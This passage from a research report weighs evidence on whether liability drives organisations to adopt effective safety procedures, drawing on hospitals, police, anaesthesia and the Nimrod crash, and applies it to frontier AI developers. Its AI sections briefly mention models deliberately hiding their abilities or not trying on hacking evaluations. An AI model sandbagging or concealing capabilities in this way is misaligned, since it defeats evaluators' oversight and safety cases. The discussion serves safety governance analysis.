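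*The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) examined whether lawsuits play this part more generally. It compared recalls that followed litigation with other recalls by size, danger of the defect and component involved, and examined six recalls individually, including those of GM's ignition switches and Takata's airbags. According to *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), a summary by the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns to protect the right to sue, the recalls that followed litigation were on average four times larger, and most involved more dangerous defects. Reynolds concluded that lawyers had uncovered defects whose existence or extent manufacturers and the regulator didn't know about.

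The comparison doesn't show that the lawsuits caused the recalls. A dangerous defect in two million cars will injure more people than a minor one in 50,000, so it will attract more lawsuits, but also more complaints to the regulator and more newspaper stories. We would therefore expect the biggest recalls to follow litigation even if the company and the regulator had ignored the lawsuits. A few enormous recalls can also distort the average. The individual cases are better evidence, because in a case like Melton's we can see what the lawyer found and who didn't know it before.

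A recall repairs cars that the company has already sold, but it isn't a change in procedure. The company could test its next model exactly as it did before. The car evidence is therefore strong on what discovery can reveal, but much weaker on whether the manufacturer then changes how it makes decisions.

Settlements can stop information uncovered in a lawsuit from reaching others. In guidance for lawyers, the car-safety regulator NHTSA (2016) called private litigation an important source of safety information, but warned that protective orders and confidential settlements can keep that information from the agency. It recommended that the parties include a clause allowing them to share it. Without such sharing, the defendant still knows what its opponents found, but the regulator can't press for a change it doesn't know is necessary, and competitors with the same flaw don't learn about it.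 This could be a serious loss for frontier AI, because there are few developers and their models may well share weaknesses.

### When fear of discovery gets in the way

Hospitals used to keep quiet about lawsuits. A risk manager at a mid-sized for-profit hospital told Schwartz that five years earlier the hospital had been a "very hush-hush environment" in which nobody discussed litigation. By the time of the interview, staff were much more willing to discuss what had gone wrong, even while a case was open.

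Part of the reason is that the law now protects many of these discussions. Every state prevents plaintiffs from obtaining at least some peer reviews, in which medical staff assess a colleague's work. Most states also protect "root cause analyses", the formal investigations hospitals conduct after serious injuries. Two hospitals in the study had limited their discussions of open lawsuits for fear of creating evidence, but began to discuss them more frankly after qualifying for a federal programme that protects safety information.

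South Carolina law protects peer reviews by physicians from discovery, but not those by nurses. The risk manager of a small for-profit hospital there said that it didn't hold nurse peer reviews for this reason, although they could have been very useful. This is only one hospital, but it is a direct report of an organisation giving up a safety procedure because of discovery, as Wagner's theory of deliberate ignorance would predict.

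By contrast, the survey found no clear sign that liability exposure deters hospitals from apologising. Many states bar plaintiffs from using a doctor's apology in court. Of the 171 surveyed hospitals in those states, 84% had a policy of apologising after unreasonable care, compared with 80% of the 35 hospitals in states without this protection. The difference was not statistically significant, though with so few hospitals in the second group, the survey could have missed a moderate effect. Safety leaders at the University of Michigan's hospitals favoured openness regardless of legal protection because discovery would eventually reveal what happened, so it was cheaper to tell the patient at the start.

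These results can be reconciled because an apology concerns an injury that the patient usually knows about already, while a peer review may produce criticism that no plaintiff would otherwise have seen. An AI developer's safety tests may also produce such criticism, but the developer can't count on a statute like those that protect hospitals. The hospital evidence therefore shows only that organisations facing lawsuits will keep candid records when the law shields the most sensitive ones from plaintiffs, which is a narrower claim than the one this report is testing. Colleagues and sometimes accreditors can review the shielded records, but courts often can't.

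### Who has the authority to act?

GM did not announce the ignition switch recall until February 2014, about ten months after the deposition in the Melton case. Its lawyers had settled with Melton's parents in September 2013. GM's general counsel later told the Senate that he first learned of the defect in February 2014. GM's legal staff had collected the claims and discovery had produced the crucial fact, but the people who knew about it either couldn't order a recall or didn't push hard enough for one.

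This complicates Ramakrishnan's argument that negligence liability makes companies safer by giving their lawyers more influence. A lawyer whose job is to close a case can do it well by settling, and may not tell engineers what he has learned. Hospitals had the same problem. Risk managers, many of them lawyers, reported to the general counsel and tended to protect information. Safety staff, mostly nurses and physicians, reported to the chief medical officer and wanted to share it.

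The hospitals in Schwartz's study had been bringing legal risk management and patient safety together. Of the 25 hospitals represented in her interviews, twelve had a single person or department in charge of both, and interviewees at most of the others described close cooperation. One risk manager met the safety staff and the hospital's senior doctors and nurses every week. If she saw a pattern in the claims, she could refer it to the quality department, which could set up a team to change the way staff worked.

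Schlanger's *Operationalizing Deterrence* (2008) studies people who handle claims at hospitals, a large retailer, and jails and prisons. She argues that it may matter whether an organisation does this work itself or pays another company. One hospital she examined created claims files and incident reports to limit its legal costs, and staff used them to find problems with care and design solutions. An outside firm that only negotiates settlements would have less reason to do this, and its staff would probably not know whom to tell about a problem.

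An insurer can sometimes get an organisation to change its procedures when nobody inside has the authority to do so. It sees claims from many clients, loses money on each one it pays, and can ask a town to adopt a written policy on the use of force before it renews the town's coverage. *An Insurance-Based Typology of Police Misconduct* (Rappaport, 2016) finds that insurers appear to regulate some kinds of police misconduct well but not others. A police department could plausibly adopt a procedure this way even if its own officials never look at the lawsuits against it.

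### Fear that spreads through a profession

An organisation may also change its procedures because a neighbouring organisation was sued. *Making Rights Real* (Epp, 2009) gives the best-developed account of how this happens. Epp, a political scientist, surveyed American police departments about their policies and compared those that had adopted many reforms with those that had adopted few. He also studied the police in Britain and two other problems that American local governments faced: sexual harassment at work and unsafe playgrounds.

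He uses the term "legalized accountability" for a combination of written rules based on legal standards, training in those rules, and internal oversight to check that employees follow them. In a police department, this might mean a rule on when officers can shoot, regular training on that rule, and an investigation of every shooting. This is close to the kind of documented procedure that matters for AI developers, and the investigations can also make it reviewable.

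In the 1960s, many American police departments gave officers little written guidance on using their guns. Civil rights lawyers brought more and more lawsuits, and in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed people to sue cities directly for unconstitutional policies. Epp argues that lawsuits alone were not enough to change police practices. Activists used them to attract publicity, while reformers within the police profession developed model rules and training. The reformers used the fear of liability, which Epp calls "fertile", to persuade reluctant colleagues to adopt them. A police chief could read about a large verdict in a professional magazine and find advice there on avoiding one, even if nobody had sued his own department.

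Schwartz found that most police departments learn almost nothing from the lawsuits against them. On Epp's account, liability could still change police procedure because professional associations and trainers had already drawn lessons from lawsuits across all departments, so each department didn't need to learn from its own. That process is good at spreading standard rules, but it is much less useful for noticing that complaints keep coming from the night shift at one police station, which requires somebody to read the department's own claims.

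Comparisons within Epp's study help show that liability mattered. By his account, police departments went further where local lawyers were ready to sue them and where chiefs had strong professional ties. British police faced weaker pressure from lawsuits for much of the period and were slower to adopt similar systems. Playgrounds are a useful case because the federal safety guidelines, first published in 1981, were voluntary, so a parks department that replaced its equipment wasn't simply obeying a regulator.

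But police chiefs with strong professional ties may have been more interested in reform to begin with, and might have adopted the new rules without any threat of lawsuits. Cities with many civil rights lawyers also tend to have active newspapers and local politicians who care about police misconduct. Britain differs from the United States in much more than its tort law; for example, few of its police officers carry guns. All of this is compatible with Epp's view that liability worked by strengthening activists and professional reformers. But we can't tell from his study how many departments would have changed if those activists and reformers had been there without the lawsuits.

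Frontier AI has a much smaller profession than policing, though the people who work on safety at the leading companies often know one another and read the same research. If one developer lost a case over a test it had skipped, the others would hear about it within days. But they would be less likely than police chiefs to find an agreed procedure they could copy.

### Other reasons for the change

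Hospitals were under several pressures besides lawsuits when they began to take safety more seriously. From 1996, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, required them to carry out root cause analyses. In 1999, the Institute of Medicine, an influential advisory body, published *To Err Is Human*, which estimated that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. The report blamed badly designed systems rather than careless individuals, and it received extensive press coverage. By 2010, hospitals in 27 states were required to report serious injuries.

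Hospitals had faced malpractice suits for decades before the safety movement without developing many of the procedures that Schwartz describes. Her interviewees remembered secrecy in those years. The timing suggests that lawsuits alone had not been enough, and that the safety movement changed how hospitals used them. Schwartz claims only that lawsuits are compatible with a culture of safety and can contribute to it. Her evidence supports that claim fairly well, but it doesn't show that hospitals adopted these procedures because patients could sue.

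It is also hard to tell how much liability influenced GM's changes. In 2014, GM appointed a head of global vehicle safety, hired more safety investigators and set up a programme for employees to report concerns. Without the Melton lawsuit, the recall might have come much later. But by the time GM made these changes, Congress and the regulator were investigating it and the story was on the evening news, so damages may have been a minor consideration.

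Some police departments collect information about lawsuits because the federal government made them. Since 1994, the US Justice Department has been able to sue police departments over patterns of misconduct. Several of the resulting agreements, including one with Los Angeles in 2001, required a database that tracked lawsuits against individual officers. In these cases, litigation produced a procedure through a court order that specified it, not through the fear of paying damages.

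A better test would follow many organisations over time and check whether each changed after being sued. *The Heat is On* does this for traffic stops, using records of stops from 2002 to 2016 and every civil lawsuit filed against a police department in North Carolina between 2003 and 2011. After a new lawsuit against their department, officers made 16% fewer stops per month. Stops of Black motorists hardly changed, however, so white motorists got most of the benefit.

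Officers evidently responded to the lawsuits, or at least to the incidents behind them, which can also bring bad press. But they may have done so without anyone writing a new rule. An AI developer could likewise drop a feature that got it sued while continuing to test its models as before. To find out whether lawsuits change procedures as well as conduct, researchers would need each organisation's written policies from before and after it was sued.

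## Do procedures adopted under threat of liability reduce harm?

An organisation can adopt a new procedure in response to a lawsuit and still injure as many people as before, because employees may ignore the procedure or it may address the wrong danger. Medicine offers the best evidence on how often this happens, because American doctors have faced lawsuits for generations and hospitals count deaths, complications and birth injuries.

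### Does more legal risk mean better care?

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals provide better care when they face more legal risk. Most showed no association. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 gave no evidence of a link and five gave limited evidence. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions showed a link. The results for childbirth were more evenly split, with nine studies showing no significant association and seven showing limited evidence of one.

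These results could still hide a real effect. Sage and Underhill (2020) point out in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* that 21 of the 37 studies measured legal risk at least partly by claims or insurance costs, which also rise when doctors are careless. If careless hospitals attract lawsuits and the lawsuits make them more careful, the two effects could cancel out in the data. Studies of changes in state law are less prone to this problem, but doctors often don't know their state's law, so a change may not affect how they work.

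Lawsuits are also a poor signal of who has been careless. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, a 1991 Harvard study by Localio and colleagues, estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals filed a claim. Some patients sued despite having received good care. A doctor who sees lawsuits as bad luck has little reason to respond by practising more carefully, especially if an insurer pays.

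Nearly all of these studies compare more liability with less. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used the US Military Health System to study the effect of having none. Active-duty personnel treated on a military base could not sue for malpractice, but their families could, as could anyone treated at a civilian hospital.

Base hospitals differ from civilian hospitals in other ways, so Frakes and Gruber used the families as a comparison group. In an invented example, treating a soldier costs $9,000 on a base and $10,000 at a civilian hospital, while treating a family member costs $9,500 and $10,000. Base care is $1,000 cheaper for soldiers but only $500 cheaper for families, so the soldiers' inability to sue would explain the remaining $500, or 5% of the civilian cost. Frakes and Gruber also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many soldiers to hospitals they could sue.

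*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), NBER's summary of a working paper by Frakes and Gruber, reports that both of the paper's methods found inpatient spending to be about 5% lower for soldiers who couldn't sue. These patients received 22% less diagnostic testing, and Frakes and Gruber saw no evidence that they died or returned to hospital more often. The result might be different elsewhere, because soldiers are healthier than most patients and military doctors are more likely to be on a salary.

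This is fairly good evidence that liability can lead to extra testing that does patients little good. It is weaker evidence about procedures, because a base hospital treated soldiers and their families in the same building. If it adopted a surgical checklist because families could sue, the soldiers would have benefited too, and the comparison would not show that benefit.

### Clear standards and large bills

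More recent malpractice research has mostly agreed with the 2020 review, with one important exception. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, compiled more than 100 findings on laws that limit malpractice suits. They conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally did not make patients worse off, but acknowledge that many of the "no effect" results may be too imprecise to detect an effect. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded this working paper, which has not been peer reviewed.

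The exception is *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), which linked caps to more preventable injuries in hospitals. It compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with other states, according to the abstract of an earlier version posted by Public Citizen. Zabinski and Black counted adverse events that hospitals can often prevent, which should respond to carelessness more than the overall death rate does. But Courtemanche and Garuccio list Zabinski and Black's result for deaths after hospitalisation as null.

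The standard that courts apply may matter more than the size of the award. In *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, Frakes and Jena (2016) studied states that changed how they defined negligence. They found signs of better treatment where the law began to require higher clinical standards, with the gains coming in areas where care had been poor. They found no decline in the quality of care after states capped damages.

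In childbirth, the most encouraging results come from limits on "joint and several" liability, which lets a patient collect the whole award from any one of several defendants. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results in which outcomes improved after states limited it, three with no effect and none in which outcomes got worse. A plausible reason is that each defendant then has to pay for its own mistakes and can't rely on a richer defendant to pay for them.

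These studies suggest that liability works better when people who could be sued know what the law requires and pay for their own failures. An AI developer facing a vague duty of reasonable care might do what military doctors seem to have done and order more tests without making anyone much safer.

### What anaesthetists learned from old claims

Anaesthesia is the best-known case of a profession using lawsuits to become safer. In the early 1980s, American anaesthetists paid some of the highest insurance premiums in medicine. In 1985 their professional body, the American Society of Anesthesiologists, began collecting insurers' files on closed claims (those settled or decided by a court). Practising anaesthetists read the files and recorded what had gone wrong.

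A large share of the worst injuries happened because the patient stopped getting enough oxygen and nobody noticed in time. In *Role of Monitoring Devices in Prevention of Anesthetic Mishaps* (Tinker et al., 1989), reviewers judged 1,097 claims and thought better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries. They thought two devices would have been enough to prevent over 90% of those: a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood through a clip on the finger, and a capnometer, which measures the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out.

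Before the national results were available, Harvard's teaching hospitals studied the claims against their own doctors and adopted written monitoring standards in 1985. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and continuously monitor breathing and circulation. The national society adopted similar standards in 1986 and required pulse oximetry from 1990. Some insurers charged less to anaesthetists who used the new monitors.

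*Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring* (Eichhorn, 1989) compared accidents at the Harvard hospitals before and after the monitoring standards were adopted. Among relatively healthy patients, anaesthesia alone caused 10 major accidents in 757,000 operations before the standards and one in 244,000 afterwards. The rate fell by about two-thirds, but if the standards had made no difference, there would still have been roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing so few accidents in the later period.

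Other evidence makes the role of the monitors less certain. In a Danish trial, Moller and colleagues (1993) randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have pulse oximetry or not. Staff using oximeters noticed low oxygen far more often, but their patients had about as many complications after surgery as the other group. *Trends in Anesthesia-related Death and Brain Damage* (Cheney and colleagues, 2006) used the society's own claims files to show that the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell steadily from 1975 to 2000. The decline began before the monitors spread and did not seem to depend on them.

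The monitors may still have helped. The Danish trial was far too small to detect a change in accidents that happen once in 75,000 operations. Better drugs and training probably contributed too, and claims files don't record how many operations went well. The standards probably prevented some deaths, but liability's clearest contribution was the information. No single hospital had enough accidents to see the pattern, but the insurers' files combined accidents from many.

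### Michigan's programme of admitting mistakes

In 2001, the University of Michigan Health System started investigating every malpractice claim itself. It admitted fault and offered compensation when it found an error, and defended its staff when it didn't. By 2003, it had connected these investigations to its patient safety work, so that the findings could change how staff worked.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared the periods before the programme began and after it was fully running. For every 100,000 patient visits and discharges, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The hospital system's liability costs fell by 59% relative to its revenue. The number of incidents staff reported to risk managers rose from 2,660 in the 2001 fiscal year to 15,650 in 2008.

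Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison group, and claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. They also measured claims rather than injuries. Fewer claims could mean that doctors hurt fewer patients, or that an honest explanation left injured patients less inclined to sue. Fewer claims could also mean that more injured patients went without compensation, since the share of closed claims that the University of Michigan Health System paid fell from 50.5% to 42.8%.

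The sixfold rise in incident reports probably reflects greater willingness to report mistakes, since staff almost certainly didn't make six times as many. More reporting is valuable in itself because it gives the system more incidents to learn from. After 2001, the system received about 80 claims a year, and by the end of the period it had nearly 200 incident reports for every claim.

A later study in Massachusetts included comparison hospitals. Fierce Healthcare reports in *Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims* that new claims fell at most of the hospitals that introduced a similar programme and stayed flat at the others. Thomas Gallagher, who studies these programmes at the University of Washington, nevertheless called their link to patient safety "largely theoretical." Much of the wider literature lacks control groups. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial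 interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* reviews 18 studies of efforts to reduce claims and complaints, 14 of which only compared the periods before and after.

Michigan's experience is good evidence that a large organisation can keep candid records and share bad news without a surge in lawsuits. This matters for AI developers who fear that their own safety reports will ruin them in court. But Michigan owns the company that insures it and employs nearly all its doctors, so it could settle a claim in its own name without asking each doctor to accept blame.

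### When the procedure is the product

A procedure can protect an organisation from liability without protecting anyone else. The sociologist Lauren Edelman used the term "symbolic compliance" for procedures that show attention to the law without changing the conduct the law is aimed at.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't spell out how employers should comply. American employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger describe how personnel managers promoted grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits when little case law supported this claim. As the procedures spread, they began to look like what any responsible employer would have, and judges started to accept them as evidence of fair treatment, a standard that employers had in effect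 helped to write.

In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, both decided in 1998, the Supreme Court held that an employer can sometimes avoid liability for a supervisor's harassment if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct the harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedure. A well-run procedure deserves some credit, but a judge may give the same credit to one that employees avoid because complaining has ended other people's careers.

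*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) tested the theory on more than 1,000 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. The study recorded whether a judge mentioned an employer's procedures, treated them as relevant, or deferred to them, which meant accepting them as evidence of compliance without asking whether they were effective. All three became more common over time. Judges were more likely to defer when the plaintiff had little power and when the legal theory required them to assess how the organisation worked.

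The researchers had only the judges' opinions and couldn't inspect the workplaces, so some of the procedures that judges deferred to may have worked. Cases that settled left no opinion to study. Still, deference without examination is a serious problem for the argument that liability makes AI safer. If courts accept the existence of a safety framework as proof of reasonable care, a developer gets the legal benefit by publishing the framework and has less reason to make it work.

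Employers' workforce figures are better evidence of which procedures had an effect. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) tracked the share of managers who were white women, black women or black men at 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and diversity ratings in managers' performance reviews did least to raise these shares. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when an employer made someone responsible for results, by setting up a committee, appointing full-time staff or writing a plan with goals. Training and mentoring also worked better in workplaces that had done this.

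Some of the difference could come from the employers rather than the procedures, because an employer that appoints a diversity manager may already care more about diversity than one that holds a training day. But the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between workplaces. In a related study, Kalev and Dobbin found that government reviews of employers' practices, which changed employers' routines directly, had stronger and longer-lasting effects than lawsuits did.

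### The Nimrod's safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Leaking or overflowing fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before, that was meant to find such dangers.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister whom the British government appointed to investigate, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the disaster. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had written it for the Ministry of Defence. The company left about 40% of the hazards it identified "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but told the ministry at the handover meeting that it had finished the work. QinetiQ, the independent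 adviser, endorsed the safety case without properly reading the reports. The head of the ministry's project team was formally responsible but delegated the task to a more junior manager and didn't supervise it closely.

Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. The safety case then became an exercise in documenting this assumption. In November 2004, during this work, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a warning, but it didn't lead anybody to question the argument.

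The ministry commissioned this safety case to meet its own safety rules, not because it feared a lawsuit, so the Nimrod example is evidence about safety documents rather than liability. It shows that an outside expert's signature adds very little if the expert hasn't read the documents. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases" focused on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry later reviewed and rejected this idea, and they criticise AI researchers for proposing risk cases as an addition to safety cases when they were meant as a replacement.

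They also identify a gap in one published template for an AI safety case. The template places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence would establish that claim. A model may fail a set of hacking tests because it lacks the skill, because the tests were badly chosen, or because it was not trying. Without that argument, a reviewer can confirm that the developer ran the tests but can't tell which of these explanations the developer has ruled out.

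In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that a developer had people who understood the system, because writing one required them. Developers now work under great time pressure and can use AI to produce text that looks coherent even if no employee understands it. Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever approves a deployment should also have to show that they can explain the safety argument, predict how the system will behave, challenge the reasoning and revise it. As a worked example, they designed tests for decision-makers at a fictional robotics company, but they have not yet tried the tests on anyone.

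### What the successes had in common

Anaesthetists were trying to prevent death and brain damage, which are hard to overlook and which reviewers could often trace to a lack of oxygen. Claims from many hospitals reached people who could write a standard for the whole profession, and that standard specified exactly what the anaesthetist in the room had to do. Michigan also sent what it learned from claims back to the people providing care. Among the employers, making someone responsible for a result that outsiders could count worked better than training everyone.

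The Nimrod team had a named official and an independent adviser who could send the document back, but neither did. Judges in Edelman's cases had the same power and often didn't use it. The power to reject a document helps only if the reviewer is willing to use it and checks whether the procedure works, not just whether it exists.

These conditions come from a small number of well-known cases, so they are plausible but not proven. Anaesthesia, unlike the other cases, also had a fairly cheap device that sounded an alarm when an otherwise invisible failure occurred. Harm might have fallen far less if the claims had revealed a danger that nobody knew how to detect.

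### How much of this holds for frontier AI?

Most of these conditions could hold for the harms that chatbots cause to individual users. A transcript shows what the model wrote, deaths and hospital admissions can be counted, and there may be enough complaints to reveal a pattern. A shared collection of closed claims would be as useful to developers as it was to anaesthetists, but confidential settlements would make it difficult to assemble. Reviewers would also need to guard against hindsight bias. Anaesthetists who read otherwise identical accounts of a patient's care rated the care much less favourably if the injury was permanent than if it was temporary (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991).

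Rare catastrophes are different, because too much harm would be done before there were enough claims to learn from. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. Even 100 comparable releases without a catastrophe would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of about 3% per release. A developer that takes comfort from several uneventful releases is reasoning much as the Nimrod team did. Harvard's anaesthetists had a million operations to count and still couldn't be sure that their standards had worked, and past releases are less informative than past operations because each new model differs from the last.

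Developers can partly make up for the lack of claims by studying near misses, as Michigan's staff did when they reported thousands of incidents that never led to a claim. Developers could examine events like the Hugging Face break-in together. But as with Weil's punitive damages, preventing near misses may not prevent the catastrophe. A developer could become very good at handling frequent, minor failures while learning little about a model that deliberately hides its abilities, and there is not yet a tool that detects deception the way a pulse oximeter detects low blood oxygen.

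Making someone responsible for a release is easier than finding a reviewer who can reject the safety case. OpenAI already leaves the release decision to its chief executive or a delegate, although the Nimrod case shows that this may mean little if that person also delegates the thinking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, and an outside evaluator with access to a model can't necessarily stop its release. A court can reject a developer's account of its own care, but in a damages case it does so after somebody has been hurt. The court could still avoid the deference that Edelman described by asking how often the procedure had delayed a release, changed a model or led someone to reject a safety case.

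## How do a company's incentives differ from a public agency's?

A court can stop a public agency from building a highway before construction begins. A company that makes a dangerous product usually faces a court only after somebody has been hurt, and the main question is then whether it owes that person money. Most of the evidence about agencies comes from lawsuits over their decisions, whereas AI developers mainly face lawsuits over injuries, so the findings may not apply to them.

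The table compares a US federal agency under judicial review with a company defending a negligence claim.

| | Agency under judicial review | Company in a negligence suit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of losing | It must decide again, often after a long delay | Damages, sometimes including punitive damages |
| Who bears the cost | The agency's staff, a project's backers and the people it would have helped | Shareholders and insurers, or the victims if the money runs out |
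| Duty to give reasons | Yes, when it decides | None in general |
| What the court sees | The administrative record | Files from discovery, plus witnesses |
| Timing | Usually before the harm | Usually after it |
| Deference | Considerable on facts and policy, little on law | Little, because a jury decides what was reasonable |
| Who may sue | People whom the decision harms or is about to harm | Injured people or their families |
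| Private settlement | Rare, because any new decision is public | Common |

There are exceptions on both sides. For example, plaintiffs can sometimes ask a court to stop a company before it does any harm. But an agency approving a pipeline can usually guess who will sue, when, and which document they will challenge, while a developer releasing a model doesn't know whom it will injure, if anyone.

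### Why an agency has to make a record

Under *Chenery*, an agency that had good reasons for a decision but never stated them can lose as if it had none. A company with good reasons but no record of them can call its engineers to testify, and it may not need to, because the plaintiff has to prove that the company was careless. A missing record therefore nearly decides the case against an agency, but only affects a company's chances of winning.

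The Federal Records Act also requires agencies to document their decisions adequately, and the Freedom of Information Act lets the public request many of those documents. Companies have narrower record-keeping duties, mostly in areas such as tax, accounting and aviation, and can otherwise choose what to document. The agencies' broader duty makes it harder to tell how much judicial review affects their record-keeping, because they would have kept many of their files even if nobody could sue.

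Agencies can sometimes avoid making a defensible record by not acting. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. An agency therefore has to give a detailed justification for banning a dangerous product, but often not for leaving it on sale. A developer can't avoid the problem as easily, since it earns nothing from a model it never uses or releases.

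### Do governments respond to money?

People can also sue public bodies for damages, which allows a closer comparison with companies. Many of these cases are "constitutional torts", in which the plaintiff claims that an official violated a constitutional right, such as by using excessive force during an arrest.

In *Making Government Pay*, Levinson (2000) makes the best-known argument that damages against governments don't work as intended. He observes that a company tries to make money, but elected officials try to win votes. Paying damages costs a government money, which matters to officials only if they also lose votes.

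*A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability* (Rosenthal, 2007) quotes an example of Levinson's in which having to pay compensation fails to deter a government from doing more harm than good. Ten citizens share the cost of government equally. A proposed regulation would give six of them $2,000 each and cost the other four $4,000 each, so it would do $16,000 of harm to produce $12,000 of benefit. If the government has to compensate the losers in full, each citizen pays $1,600 in tax. The six who benefit are still $400 better off, so they vote for the regulation and it passes. A company that received the whole $12,000 and had to pay the whole $16,000 would not go ahead.

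Levinson applies the same reasoning to the police. A policy of randomly searching young men in high-crime areas might lead to many successful lawsuits and still be popular with most voters. He adds that compensation can make a bad policy easier to adopt, because people who expect payment have less reason to oppose it.

*In Defense of Making Government Pay* (Gilles, 2001) replies that damages do deter misconduct. Police officers have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violate clearly established law. Gilles thinks the conduct they can still be sued for is so bad that society wants none of it, so there is no need to worry about deterring it too much. She also argues that lawsuits hurt governments politically by exposing embarrassing facts.

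Rosenthal doubts this second argument. He can't think of a major government scandal that a tort plaintiff uncovered. Reporters and political opponents already have strong reasons to look for misconduct, and a police investigation revealed the Rampart corruption scandal in Los Angeles. He adds that if lawsuits did produce damaging publicity, officials might overpay plaintiffs to keep them quiet. But he sets a high bar by asking for major scandals. Los Angeles County appointed a commission to investigate its Sheriff's Department after several years of large settlements and judgments, which is close to what Gilles describes.

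Rosenthal thinks governments do respond to damages, but for political reasons. When he was a senior lawyer for the city of Chicago, it employed risk managers and fought its cases hard, whereas Levinson's theory implies that his colleagues would be indifferent to liability. His explanation is that elected officials want to spend public money on their supporters. They can't do that with money that goes to a plaintiff, who is unlikely to thank them for it. They should therefore be willing to pay for precautions that save more than they cost. *Defending Qualified Immunity* similarly argues that a city that pays its employees' damages has a reason to train them to follow settled law.

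As evidence, Rosenthal cites the many statutes in which legislatures have limited governments' liability. These show that politicians dislike paying damages, but not that they respond by preventing injuries. A government can avoid paying damages without making anyone safer, either by passing an immunity law or by fighting every claim. Companies can lobby for an immunity law but can't pass one. Money probably still influences governments, though less predictably than it influences companies.

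### Who pays when the police lose

Even if a city's politicians care about damages, the people who make daily decisions may never notice the cost. From 2006 to 2011, police officers paid $171,300 of the $735 million that plaintiffs received in 9,225 civil rights cases, according to The Week's *Police don't pay damages in civil rights cases*. That is about 0.02%, or less than $19 per case. The officers' employers almost always paid on their behalf. The figures come from Joanna Schwartz's research on 81 police agencies.

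A follow-up study, *How Governments Pay* (Schwartz, 2016), examined where the employers found the money. Half of the law enforcement agencies in the 100 jurisdictions studied contributed in some way, although many scholars had assumed that the money came from a city's or county's general funds and that its police department lost nothing. Of the 62 largest agencies, 36 contributed to settlements and judgments. Of the 38 smaller ones, 14 contributed to settlements, judgments or insurance premiums.

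However, contributing to payouts doesn't always reduce what a police department can spend on other things. Some departments receive a separate allocation for lawsuits, can't spend any surplus on anything else, and rely on the general fund if they exceed it. A police chief in that position has no budgetary reason to prevent lawsuits, even though the accounts show millions of dollars leaving the department. Schwartz also told CBS News that police misconduct payouts come to less than 1% of the local government's budget in most jurisdictions.

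Small departments can be much more exposed, even when they contribute nothing to liability payouts. Their towns often rely on outside insurers, and some agencies lost their coverage and shut down after refusing an insurer's demands to change policies or personnel.

Schwartz's study is much better evidence on who pays liability costs than on whether those costs change police behaviour, and she is cautious about the second question. Some officials told her that liability costs led them to reduce risks, while others said they would have done so anyway. Insurers' demands seemed to have a stronger effect than budget pressure.

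### Immunity for discretionary decisions

Many injuries cost the government nothing because of sovereign immunity, the doctrine that nobody can sue a government for damages unless it consents. Rosenthal bases the federal version on the constitutional rule that only Congress can authorize spending from the Treasury. In *District of Columbia v. Eslin* (1901), plaintiffs had already won judgments when Congress forbade their payment, and the Supreme Court held that no court could enforce them.

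Congress gave partial consent to suits against the United States in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The Act makes the government liable for torts roughly as a private person would be, but rules out punitive damages. It also keeps immunity for "discretionary" functions, whether or not an official abused the discretion. In Rosenthal's 2007 count, 33 states had a similar statutory exception, 42 capped damages against public bodies or their employees, and 40 had immunity from punitive damages. Vladeck writes in *Damages as a Missing Deterrent* that federal officers who violate the Constitution now have almost no prospect of losing a damages suit, even when they break clearly established law.

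The discretionary-function exception covers decisions that involve a choice based on public policy, such as how to divide a limited budget among several safety programmes, but not violations of mandatory rules. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine alleged that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore such a requirement.

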